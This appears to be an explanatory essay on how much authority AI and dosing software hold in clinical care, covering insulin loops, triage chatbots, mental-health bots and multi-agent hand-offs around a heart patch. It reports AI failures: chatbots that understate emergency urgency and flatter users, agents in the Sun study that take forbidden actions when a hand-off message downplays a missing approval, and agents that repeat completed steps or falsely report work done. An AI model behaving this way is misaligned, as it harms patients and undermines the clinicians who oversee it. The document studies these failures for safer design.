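A control loop takes a measurement, compares it with a target, makes a change and then measures again. Before software can adjust a dose this way, someone has to settle five things. Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes starts taking insulin once a day. Her doctor might approve a rule like this one, which is invented and simplified:

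- Measurement: her blood glucose each morning before breakfast.
- Target: 80 to 130 mg/dL.
- Permitted change: 2 more units if the average of the last three mornings is above the target.
- Limit: no more than 40 units without the doctor's agreement.
- Stop rule: no further increases after a reading below 70, and a call to the clinic after a reading below 54.

If she starts on 10 units and needs 24, she needs seven increases of two units each. That takes three weeks if the dose goes up every three days, but 21 months if it goes up only at quarterly appointments. A doctor would make larger increases at those appointments, but these are riskier when nobody checks the result for three months.

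The software has authority only over the changes that this rule allows.

### Automated insulin delivery

The closed-loop pumps mentioned earlier are also called automated insulin delivery systems. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested one that adjusts insulin every five minutes by comparing current and predicted glucose with a preset target of 120 or 150 mg/dL. According to Maaz and colleagues, these systems are already the preferred option under current standards for people with type 1 diabetes who can use them safely.

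Most insulin delivery systems automate only part of dosing. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* explains that users of "hybrid" systems generally have to start a dose before each meal, matched to the carbohydrate they are about to eat. These systems automate the background insulin but only augment mealtime dosing, where the patient decides on the dose with the pump's help.

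The largest trial in type 2 diabetes is *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 319 adults on insulin to an automated system or their existing method, and gave everyone a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with automation and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. Patients with the automated system also spent more of the day with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours. One patient in the automated group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

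Since both groups had sensors, the benefit probably came from the pump and its program, not from extra information. But the trial was short, and the pump's manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes Care, paid for it.

Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) pooled nine trials with 714 adults who had type 2 diabetes in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*. Automation increased the time glucose stayed in the target range by about 18 percentage points without increasing the time it was too low. The researchers rated the certainty of the first finding as low and the second as moderate.

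The gain was larger with fully automated systems, which don't need the patient to announce meals, than with hybrid ones (23 points versus 13). Some of this difference may come from a weaker comparison rather than from full automation itself. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes two trials of a fully automated system in which the comparison group wore sensors with hidden readings. In the hybrid trial by Kudva and colleagues, the comparison group could see their readings and respond to them.

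Patients also need to cope when the automation stops. In one of the fully automated trials in people on dialysis, a patient had severe hypoglycaemia while the program was not running. A commentary reported in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) warns that users have to be attentive and able to troubleshoot. Maaz and colleagues list other events after which a specialist should be involved again, including pregnancy, another illness, repeated hypoglycaemia and equipment failure.

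A caregiver can watch over the device instead of the patient. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a trial of a hybrid pump in 30 people, average age 69, who needed residential care. Their time in the target range rose from 34% to 63%, and both patients and caregivers were highly satisfied. For patients like these, the clinic should record which caregiver will respond if the pump fails at night.

### A voice assistant for insulin doses

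Insulin pumps deliver doses for the patient, but many patients inject their own insulin. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a program on a smart speaker for adults with type 2 diabetes who took insulin once a day. The patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range and the rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and the program replied with the dose to take.

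The trial randomly assigned 32 patients to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks.

| Result | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Patients with controlled glucose at eight weeks | 81% | 25% |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

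The program dealt with all 11 episodes in its group by lowering the dose, and neither group had a severe episode.

These are large differences, but the trial mostly compared frequent dose changes with rare ones. AI handled the conversation, and fixed rules from published guidelines determined the dose. Nayak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients given education and support safely adjusted their own insulin. The trial therefore doesn't show that the speaker is better than a printed rule and a weekly call from a nurse.

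Average glucose also rose in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers screened 330 people to enrol these 32. The program depended on what patients reported, so if someone misread 110 on the meter as 210, it would produce the wrong dose even though its rule was correct.

The patient could veto any dose by not injecting it, but someone new to insulin may have little basis for doing so. Patients do sometimes reject a program's advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers a trial in which patients accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses suggested by an AI calculator, compared with 93.5% of those from a standard calculator. In another trial, hospital doctors accepted 98.9% of a different system's suggestions.

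A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad. A patient may refuse a dose because they are about to go for a long walk, which isn't in the calculator's data, or because they don't trust a good suggestion. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to check patients' glucose after they refused.

### Why blood pressure is harder

Tablets for high blood pressure lack most of the features that make insulin dosing easy to automate, such as quick feedback on each change.

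| | Automated insulin pump | Blood-pressure tablets |
|---|---|---|
| New readings | Every few minutes | Usually when the patient puts on a cuff |
| Time until a change shows its effect | Hours | Days to weeks |
| What the software would change | The amount of one drug | The doses of several drugs, and which ones to use |
| Main harm from too much | Low glucose, which the sensor detects | Low pressure, which a cuff can detect, but also side effects it cannot |
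| Who gives the dose | The pump | The patient |

Side effects are a particular problem. Fierce Biotech's *Closed Loop Medicine's dose-personalizing smartphone app boosts hypertension treatment success in study* describes an app that uses patients' reports to help personalise doses of a drug that can make the legs and ankles swell. A loop that used only blood pressure readings could keep raising the dose while the swelling got worse. Much of diabetes care is hard to automate for similar reasons. Maaz and colleagues want clinicians to remain responsible for choosing non-insulin drugs and for judging how frailty, memory problems and a patient's other medicines affect treatment.

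There is still a strong case for trying AI in the treatment of high blood pressure. According to PHTI, nearly half of American adults have the condition, and only one in four of them has it under control, even though effective drugs are generally cheap. Its 2026 report on a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies proposes AI for nearly every step of care: monitoring patients at home, detecting risk, guiding patients through care, and starting and adjusting drugs. Participants broadly accepted AI for collecting data, educating patients and checking medication lists. They agreed less about how closely clinicians should oversee treatment decisions.

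At Level 3 of PHTI's scale, software sends patients dose changes under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a safety threshold is crossed. At Level 4, which remains hypothetical, software starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a smaller step, since a renewal continues a treatment someone has already chosen.

PHTI says evidence is building for Levels 3 and 4, but the randomised trials it cites tested Levels 1 and 2, where a clinician decides on or approves every change. For Level 3 it cites a pilot of automated coaching, *The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention* (Leitner, Chiang and colleagues). That program gave lifestyle advice, such as to exercise more, and did not adjust drugs, which would be much riskier to automate. The trial also had no control group.

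*Artificial intelligence-assisted personalised dose titration for hypertension* (2026) is a pilot randomised trial of the CURATE.AI dosing system, presented at a European cardiology congress in August. It tested safety and feasibility, so larger trials would still have to show whether software that adjusts doses without a clinician controls blood pressure better than clinicians do.

The choice of comparison group will matter in those trials. *UCSF-led hypertension strategy improves blood pressure control across UC Health* (Lutton, 2026) describes a five-step medication protocol that the University of California's health system built into its electronic records. The share of patients with controlled blood pressure rose by about 6 percentage points, or an estimated 4,860 more people. If a trial compares autonomous software only with ordinary care, the AI could get credit for a benefit that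 comes from following any good protocol. A better trial would add a third group in which clinicians use the same protocol as the software.

Such a trial should measure time to control, as PHTI suggests, but also fainting, falls, kidney injury and emergency visits. Workshop participants disagreed about whether to start with low-risk patients, who have less to lose, or with people with little access to care, who could gain the most. They also doubted that every new version of a model could have its own randomised trial. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify skipping a trial of the first version.

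### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Dosing software starts with a diagnosis and a treatment target, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has neither and has to decide which facts to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. They asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

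When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group of people without the models. The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases, while their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without the models.

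Conversation transcripts suggest that information was lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, often because people had left out important details. Users began with incomplete information in 16 of 30 sampled conversations and added more in only 7 of those. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

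The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are old, and newer ones probably ask better questions. The participants were imagining the symptoms, and a person with a real headache may describe it better. But the study is a good reason to distrust tests without real users, because neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well the participants did.

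One remedy is a chatbot that asks follow-up questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker to test whether such questions make its list of likely diagnoses more accurate. A more accurate list would fix only the first loss of information, because people would still have to understand the list and act on it.

### Tests of urgency advice

For someone at home, the most important question is often how soon to get help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

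The figure attracted a lot of attention, but it comes from only four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in an additional test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six general-purpose models on the same four emergencies. The original test required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions. In that format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. When they answered patient-style messages in their own words, they underestimated it in 50%, but all of those errors were recommendations for same-day care. The 52% is therefore not a reliable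 estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor on the telephone also relies on what the patient reports, but waits for the answer before giving advice. A patient who reads "go to hospital if you are struggling to breathe" has to decide alone what counts as struggling, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

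Newer models still make these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These figures are rough because each is based on 50 responses.

### When information decides who gets care

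Chatbots often come with a disclaimer that they provide information, not diagnosis or treatment. The patient formally makes the decision, so the mode is augmentation. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that these services still act as triage tools for the people who consult them. If a chatbot advises a woman with chest pain that she can wait until Monday and she waits, its advice has determined her care for the weekend, whatever the disclaimer's legal effect.

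No clinician sees the people whom a chatbot wrongly reassures, as with unflagged scans that nobody reads. Suppose 1,000 people with high-risk breathing problems follow a chatbot's advice, and it underestimates the urgency 8% of the time. Eighty of them will wait too long, and no clinic will have a record of the advice.

Bean and colleagues found that people don't always follow a chatbot's advice, so its influence is smaller than that calculation implies. It is probably greatest when the advice matches what the patient hoped to hear. Family and friends can also influence the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from them that played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% without such remarks. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the recommendations stayed within an acceptable range.

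A chatbot has much less influence over access to care when the patient already has an appointment. If the chatbot leaves out an important question, the doctor can still ask it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's visit. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used the guided versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They were surveyed straight after the conversation, so the study didn't show whether their visits went better.

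### Mental-health chatbots

In coping support, the last of the care phases, patients may spend the most time with AI and the least with a clinician. PHTI distinguishes general-purpose models that people use for emotional support, wellness chatbots that offer coaching, and clinical-grade chatbots that deliver psychotherapy.

The main argument for therapy chatbots is access to care. More than one in five American adults has a mental illness, and many never get treatment because of its cost or a shortage of clinicians. PHTI's workshop participants argued that the realistic alternative to a good chatbot may be an unskilled therapist, an unvalidated app or nothing. Chatbots are also available at any hour. PHTI cites studies in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. It also cites a 2025 trial of Therabot, which was the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot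 built on generative AI.

This supports purpose-built chatbots for people with mild or moderate symptoms, but it is much weaker support for the general-purpose models that most people use. PHTI cites an estimate that these models are 50% more sycophantic than humans, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter the user. A therapist often needs to challenge a distorted belief, such as a patient's conviction that their family would be better off without them, and agreeing with it could be dangerous.

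PHTI cites OpenAI data suggesting that 1.2 million users a week have conversations with its chatbot that indicate suicidal thoughts. At that scale, even a small failure rate affects many people. The data don't show that the chatbot caused those thoughts, and some people may be telling it things they have told no one else.

Tests have found serious failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner always appeared when a man who had thought about taking pills described only his symptoms, but never when the message also included normal blood results. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that in crisis cases, ChatGPT gave a complete response 40% of the time, Gemini 27% and Doubao 13%.

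The access argument is strongest for teaching coping skills, where a poor suggestion usually does little harm and the patient can ignore it, and weakest for recognising a crisis. PHTI accepts that people cannot review every message, so software has to select which conversations a person sees. The software should offer human help at a low threshold, because an unnecessary offer does far less harm than a missed crisis. A link to a crisis line may not be enough for people with severe depression, who may be unable to use it, so a service that treats them needs staff who can contact them.

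## Why authority changes at hand-offs

When a chatbot passes a suicidal user to a counsellor, the counsellor receives information about the task and takes over responsibility for it. The counsellor can do things that the chatbot can't, such as phoning the user's family or sending someone to the house. A hand-off like this can change how much authority software should have over the next step, even if the software's capabilities haven't changed.

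The earlier heart sensor example from Safavi-Naini and colleagues illustrates this. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The episodes come and go, so a short recording at a clinic could easily miss them. The patient therefore wears a patch at home that records the heart's electrical activity, and a chain of AI agents processes the recording.

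### The heart patch, step by step

The patch records continuously. When the software detects an abnormal rhythm, one agent turns the trace into clinical features, such as heart rate and episode length, and another classifies the episode by urgency. The system sends a summary to the patient's clinician while prompting the patient to report recent symptoms and missed medication. If the clinician confirms, the system sets out the details of the case and dispatches an ambulance.

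| Step | Recipient | Reasoning stage | Mode | Reason for the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the signal | Other software (ecosystem-facing) | Input | Automation | The patch records with nobody watching |
| Extracting features | The classification agent (ecosystem-facing) | Data processor | Automation | No person looks at the features before the next agent uses them |
| Classifying urgency | The clinician (provider-facing) | Hypothesis | Augmentation | The rating is one input to the clinician's reasoning |
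| Sending the message | The clinician (provider-facing) | Action | Automation for routine alerts, augmentation for serious ones | A serious alert needs a clinician's judgement |
| Asking about symptoms | The patient (patient-facing) | Input | Augmentation | The answers add to the history that the clinician weighs |
| Dispatching an ambulance | The emergency service (ecosystem-facing) | Action | Augmentation of the decision, automation of the request | A clinician must confirm an act that is hard to undo |

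Safavi-Naini and colleagues leave some of the table's entries implicit, including the recipients of the first two steps and the mode of the dispatch. These entries are inferred from the paper's definitions.

The first hand-off they point out is between two pieces of software. The mode still changes there from automation to augmentation, because a clinician will weigh the second agent's output, but only for episodes that reach the clinician. If the agent rates an episode as trivial and sends no message, the software has decided that case by itself. At the next hand-off, the chain splits into one branch to the patient and another to the emergency service, each with its own authority and line of accountability.

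The paper is less convincing about the message. It suggests automation for routine alerts and augmentation for those with serious consequences, but the software seems to send both kinds without anyone's approval. They differ in how much thought the clinician should give the message afterwards, which is part of the clinician's decision, not the sending. Sending would be augmented if a person checked each message before it went out, as technicians now do with many long heart recordings.

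The paper counts three authority modes in this example, including monitoring, but doesn't assign monitoring to any step. Perhaps the term refers to the continuous recording, but the paper classes that as automation, and it is patient surveillance in any case. Monitoring could happen alongside the chain of steps. For example, a program could compare each month's urgency ratings with clinicians' responses, and tell clinicians if they often dismiss alerts that later prove serious. Those clinicians might change their habits, but the program would not affect any patient's care on the day.

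### Five reasons for a different mode

One reason is that the new recipient may be more or less able to contest the software's output. If the software reports ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, a cardiologist can look at the trace and disagree, but a general practitioner (GP) may not be able to. In *High Diagnostic Accuracy of Long-Term Electrocardiogram Interpretation by General Practitioners*, 40 GPs read ten test recordings and did well on common rhythm problems. But in one recording where an algorithm reported a short run of ventricular tachycardia and cardiologists found only a normal rhythm, 31 of the 40 GPs also recorded ventricular tachycardia. Most of them would therefore not have corrected this false alarm, and the study recommends that GPs readily consult a cardiologist. A hospital that redirects its alerts from cardiologists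 to GPs gives the software more authority, even if it only meant to save the cardiologists time.

The recipient may also have different information. The patch records the rhythm, the patient knows whether they have fainted, and the clinician knows what last year's trace looked like. Some information is lost at each hand-off, as when the clinician gets a summary instead of the trace. But an agent that monitors the patient between appointments can have newer data than any professional. That is a good reason to let the agent decide when to raise an alarm, but a weaker reason to let it decide what to do next, because that decision depends on much that the patch can't record, such as fainting.

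The next step may be harder to undo. If the software misreads a trace, someone can read it again later if the trace still exists. A patch that stores only the episodes its software flags makes feature extraction irreversible, because nobody can review what the software discarded. People can easily miss this because extraction seems harmless compared with sending an ambulance. The hospital can make extraction far safer by keeping the full recording.

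Authority also depends on the legal power to act. Software may have a working connection to a pharmacy or an emergency service without any right to use it. *XFlow* (2026) describes a system for programming the work of several agents, in which separate rules determine where the work may go next and who owns the next action. Ownership passes only when a stated condition holds, such as a completed review. In the heart patch example, the clinician can approve a request for an ambulance, but the ambulance service normally decides how urgently to respond and which crew to send, so it is more accurate to say that the system requests an ambulance than that it dispatches one.

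Finally, a hand-off may change who answers for harm. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about AI agents that carry out work instead of only advising on it. One theme was that people can delegate an action to an agent without delegating responsibility for it. The interviewees also expected automation to shift work more than reduce it, with less routine administration but more checking of the agent's work and more exceptions to handle. They had volunteered for the study and were mostly describing what they expected, so the interviews don't show how responsibility works out in practice. But clinicians who expect to be blamed for an agent's actions have good reason to want a say in them.

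These reasons can conflict. When an alert goes to a patient instead of a nurse, the recipient knows more about the symptoms but is much less able to question the reading of the trace. The hospital could then use the software to ask the patient detailed questions, but not to tell the patient that nothing is wrong.

### The same function in different hands

It is tempting to think of automation as replacing one part of a system with another that does the same job. Mulligan and Nissenbaum, who study how values enter the design of technology, argue against this in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020). Two parts may be interchangeable in function but still operate differently and connect differently with everything around them. Replacing one with the other can therefore change the ethics and politics of the whole system. Their model, as Abdu, Chambers and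 colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (2024), examines five elements:

- what the system and its parts do
- which people and technologies are involved
- which of them deal with one another
- how one acts on another
- what triggered the change

Abdu and colleagues apply the model to the US Census Bureau, which has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential. Its experts used to do this by swapping individual records and suppressing some tables. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds random noise to the figures before publication. The function was ostensibly the same, but a few abstract choices, such as how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy, replaced many particular choices about records. Demographers could no longer follow the process with confidence, and computer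 scientists took over much of the responsibility for it. The Bureau also stopped publishing exact populations for the smallest areas. It was far more open about the new method than the old one, but it didn't gain the trust it had hoped for.

Authority also shifts when software takes over the reading of heart recordings. A technician can judge each doubtful episode individually, while software applies thresholds that its developer chose in advance. The developer, rather than the technicians, therefore decides how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed episodes. The doctor also no longer has a technician to call about an odd trace. A hospital could keep some of this control by insisting on setting the thresholds itself, but it would need staff who understand them.

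People in sensitive areas of care seem to notice such changes. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on their work in peer support and in advance care planning, where people discuss the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Participants worried less about technical accuracy than about issues such as whether the AI would represent their decisions properly or blur who was accountable. Accuracy probably matters more in reading a heart trace, which is less personal.

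### Replacing the technician

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*. They used recordings from 14,606 American patients who had worn a heart monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. With the help of older software, 167 technicians had reviewed the recordings beat by beat and picked out episodes for the patients' doctors. The researchers ran a newer program, DeepRhythmAI, on the same recordings. Panels made up mostly of cardiologists then judged 5,235 short strips without seeing how the technicians or the AI had classified the beats.

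The main comparison covered "critical" rhythm problems, such as atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds or a pause of at least 3.5 seconds between heartbeats. A miss counted only if the reader overlooked every such episode in the patient's recording.

| Result | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for critical rhythm problems | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed findings per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
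| False findings per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Share of ventricular tachycardia findings that were right | 27.2% | 67.7% |

For 1,000 patients with 14-day recordings, this works out to about 41 fewer missed findings with the AI and about 98 more false ones. That seems a good trade if a doctor can dismiss a false finding after a quick look at the strip. The AI's advantage was greater in longer recordings. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the AI to miss a critical problem in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure and the limits of human memory as possible reasons.

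They conclude that reporting by the AI alone is safe, partly because the program exceeds benchmarks from guidelines on a blood test for heart attacks, under which at least 99% of negative results and 70% of positive results should be correct. But the technicians met both benchmarks too, with 99.1% and 82.7%, even though they missed about a fifth of the critical problems. As with skin cancer referrals, a high share of correct negatives is easy to achieve when most patients don't have the condition. The direct comparison with technicians is much better evidence for the AI.

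The study has other weaknesses, though none seems likely to reverse the result. If both the AI and the technician missed a problem, nobody counted it, so both sensitivities may be too high. The technicians might have done better with more modern software, but unlike the AI, they were given each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring. Medicalgorithmics makes both the monitor and the program, and its staff took part in the research, although the steering group met without the company's employees. The results may not apply to other programs or monitors.

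In the heart patch example, the study supports automating feature extraction, including naming the rhythm. It provides no evidence about rating urgency, which depends on the patient. The study counted thirty seconds of atrial fibrillation as critical, but the patient with the patch already has atrial fibrillation, so another such episode may not be new information. The study also didn't test the later steps. No doctor acted on the AI's reports, so the results can't show whether doctors would properly handle the extra false findings or whether patients would be healthier.

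The figures for ventricular tachycardia show why evidence for one step shouldn't carry over to the next. A finding that is right 27% of the time may be acceptable as an alert to a doctor, because the rhythm is dangerous and the doctor can check the strip. If the same finding summoned an ambulance automatically, nearly three-quarters of those ambulances would go to patients who did not have ventricular tachycardia, though some might have another rhythm problem. The program would be equally accurate in both cases, but its errors would have far more serious consequences in the second.

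### Authority along a chain

Safavi-Naini and colleagues say that authority "does not compose predictably" when agents work in a chain. They imagine a clinician who uses one agent's output as advice, unaware that a later agent forms a diagnosis automatically. They argue that the chain as a whole may then have more authority than anyone approved for any single agent in it.

Their example doesn't quite show that, because the second agent already works under automation. It does show a clinician who is mistaken about how much authority the chain has, which is a serious problem. A clearer case would be a hospital that approves one agent to advise on urgency and another to place ambulance requests that a clinician has confirmed. If a programmer connects them so that a rating of "urgent" counts as confirmation, software decides who gets an ambulance, even though both agents do what they did before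 and nobody approved the change.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues support their claim by citing *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the accuracy of coordinated agents and a single agent under heavy workloads. That comparison does not address authority, so the claim needs other support.

Some evidence comes from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on simulated office tasks, not medicine. One agent reviewed a request and correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing approval. The next step produced a hand-off message, and another agent chose an action from that message without access to the full policy. When the message stated the obstacle in full, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the message deferred responsibility for the obstacle,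 the agent chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time. In one example, the message still mentioned that a security approval was missing but called it a formality, and the agent asked to send the document anyway.

No agent in that chain had the authority to waive the approval, but the effect was the same as if one had waived it. A clinical chain could fail in the same way if the instruction "do not request an ambulance until the cardiologist confirms" were passed on as "cardiologist's confirmation pending". The percentages don't transfer to hospitals, because the researchers had told the last agent to trust the message and not to let mere caveats stop it, which made forbidden actions more likely.

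In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues used a set of mostly damaged messages and told the last agent to check for authorisation before it acted. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the messages were as damaged as before. An agent that can request an ambulance should therefore check for the clinician's confirmation itself, preferably in the record where the clinician entered it, rather than rely on an earlier agent's account.

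### Testing the most-restrictive-step rule

Safavi-Naini and colleagues propose that a chain should not present its output with more authority than its most restrictive step allows, unless explicit governance covers the behaviour of the whole chain. To apply this rule, we can rank the modes by how much they let software do, from monitoring (the most restrictive) to automation (the least).

The rule works well for the heart patch when its steps run in series. Signal capture and feature extraction are automated, but urgency classification is only augmentation, so the chain may only augment. A clinician therefore has to decide before an ambulance sets off, and the hospital can't connect the urgency rating directly to the ambulance request. Many clinical systems also run in series. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of studies of clinical multi-agent systems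 use a sequential pipeline, in which each agent passes its output to the next.

Even when the steps run in series, the rule ignores their order. In the laser eye operations described earlier, the surgeon settles the plan and the laser then carries it out. If software advised on the plan, that step would be augmentation and the cutting would be automation. This combination would count against the procedure under the rule, even though the surgeon has already made the decision that matters. Special governance could permit it, but permission would then depend on the governance, and the rule would add little.

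The rule can also be too permissive. Suppose the automated extraction step discards a dangerous episode as noise, so the clinician never learns of it and nobody calls the patient. The chain still complies, because the rule limits the authority of the outputs a chain presents, and here it presented none.

The rule gives an absurd result when a monitor runs alongside the chain. Suppose the hospital adds the monthly program that reviews how clinicians respond to alerts. That program works in monitoring mode, so it may not directly influence current decisions. If the rule extended that limit to the whole system, the heart patch could no longer alert anyone, and the hospital would have to switch off its alarms because it had added a safety check.

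Safavi-Naini and colleagues' rule covers only steps "in the sequence", so it can fairly be read as excluding a monitor beside the chain. That reading removes the absurdity in this case. But they put the agent that retrieves laboratory values in monitoring mode, and that agent is certainly in the sequence. By their own labels, the rule would prevent any chain that begins by looking up a blood result from being used to advise a doctor, unless someone wrote special governance for it.

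Supervised and voting layouts also cause problems. In the radiology review, 36% of the studies used a supervising agent that delegates tasks and combines the results, and 9% used voting, in which several agents do the same task. A supervisor may call on different agents for different patients, so the most restrictive step could vary from one patient to the next. With voting, a hospital could raise the system's permitted authority by removing the one agent approved only for augmentation, even though this would reduce checking.

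A better approach is to apply the earlier test to each action that could harm a patient, by asking whether anyone was able to stop it and had enough information and time to do so. If not, the action is automated, however the individual agents are labelled. A monitor beside the chain doesn't affect the answer, because it can't stop anything. For an action that didn't happen, such as a call that the patient never got, the question is who could have noticed that it was missing.

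This approach also works when an agent asks another agent, rather than a person, for confirmation. Safavi-Naini and colleagues would allow this if the second agent has proven competency in the next step. The second agent may well catch errors, but if it approves the ambulance, no person has made that decision. A log entry that reads "confirmed" should therefore identify who or what confirmed it.

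### How many events end in contact

Authority also depends on whether the hand-off happens at all. A clinician formally decides what to do about every serious episode, but can't decide about an episode that never reaches them. Even when each step is fairly reliable, many episodes can be lost along the way. The figures below are invented. They follow 1,000 serious episodes, and each percentage applies to the episodes left after the previous step.

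| Step | Success rate | Episodes left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software detects the episode | 98% | 980 | 20 |
| The alert reaches the clinic | 95% | 931 | 49 |
| A clinician acknowledges it in time | 90% | 838 | 93 |
| Someone reaches the patient | 85% | 712 | 126 |

If the steps are independent, someone speaks to the patient in only about 71% of serious episodes (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85), even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98% detection.

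The weakest steps don't involve AI. Perfect detection would add only about 15 successful contacts per 1,000 episodes. Raising the share of patients whom staff can reach from 85% to 95% would add about 84, and might require only a second phone number. But better detection matters a great deal when detection starts out poor. If the software found only 80% of episodes, close to the technicians' sensitivity in the study by Johnson and colleagues, 58% would end in contact.

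Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The multiplication doesn't need this assumption if the hospital measured each rate only among the episodes that had passed the step before. In practice, though, the rates often come from separate places, such as a manufacturer's test of detection and a clinic's general record of phone calls. There are several reasons why they might not be independent:

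- A patient who lives where mobile coverage is poor may have trouble both sending the alert and receiving the call.
- At three in the morning, the clinician may be slow to respond and the patient may be asleep.
- The patients in most danger may be the hardest to reach, because someone who has fainted can't answer the phone.
- A more sensitive program may produce so many false alerts that clinicians respond more slowly to all of them.

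The last of these can cancel part of an improvement. If raising detection from 80% to 98% caused timely acknowledgement to fall from 90% to 80%, about 63% of episodes would end in contact, up from 58% but well short of the 71% the hospital expected. If acknowledgement fell below about 73%, patients would be worse off than they were before detection improved.

Dependence between failures can raise the total as well as lower it. Suppose the four rates are right for the whole group of 1,000 episodes, but we don't know how the failures overlap. If every failure affected a different episode, 320 episodes would fail and 68% would end in contact. If all the failures fell on the same 150 episodes, 85% would end in contact. Even at 85%, the failed episodes might belong to the same few patients, whom the system would fail repeatedly. A hospital should therefore look at who the missed patients are as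 well as how many there are.

Agents that pass work to one another create a further kind of dependence. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) observes that an agent may repeat an operation even when the hand-off message correctly records it as complete. In the heart patch example, that could mean sending a second ambulance. The paper also warns that if one agent wrongly reports that a job is done, a later agent could skip it, although the paper's experiments covered only single hand-offs. For example, if the log wrongly records that someone has contacted the patient, nobody else might try to.

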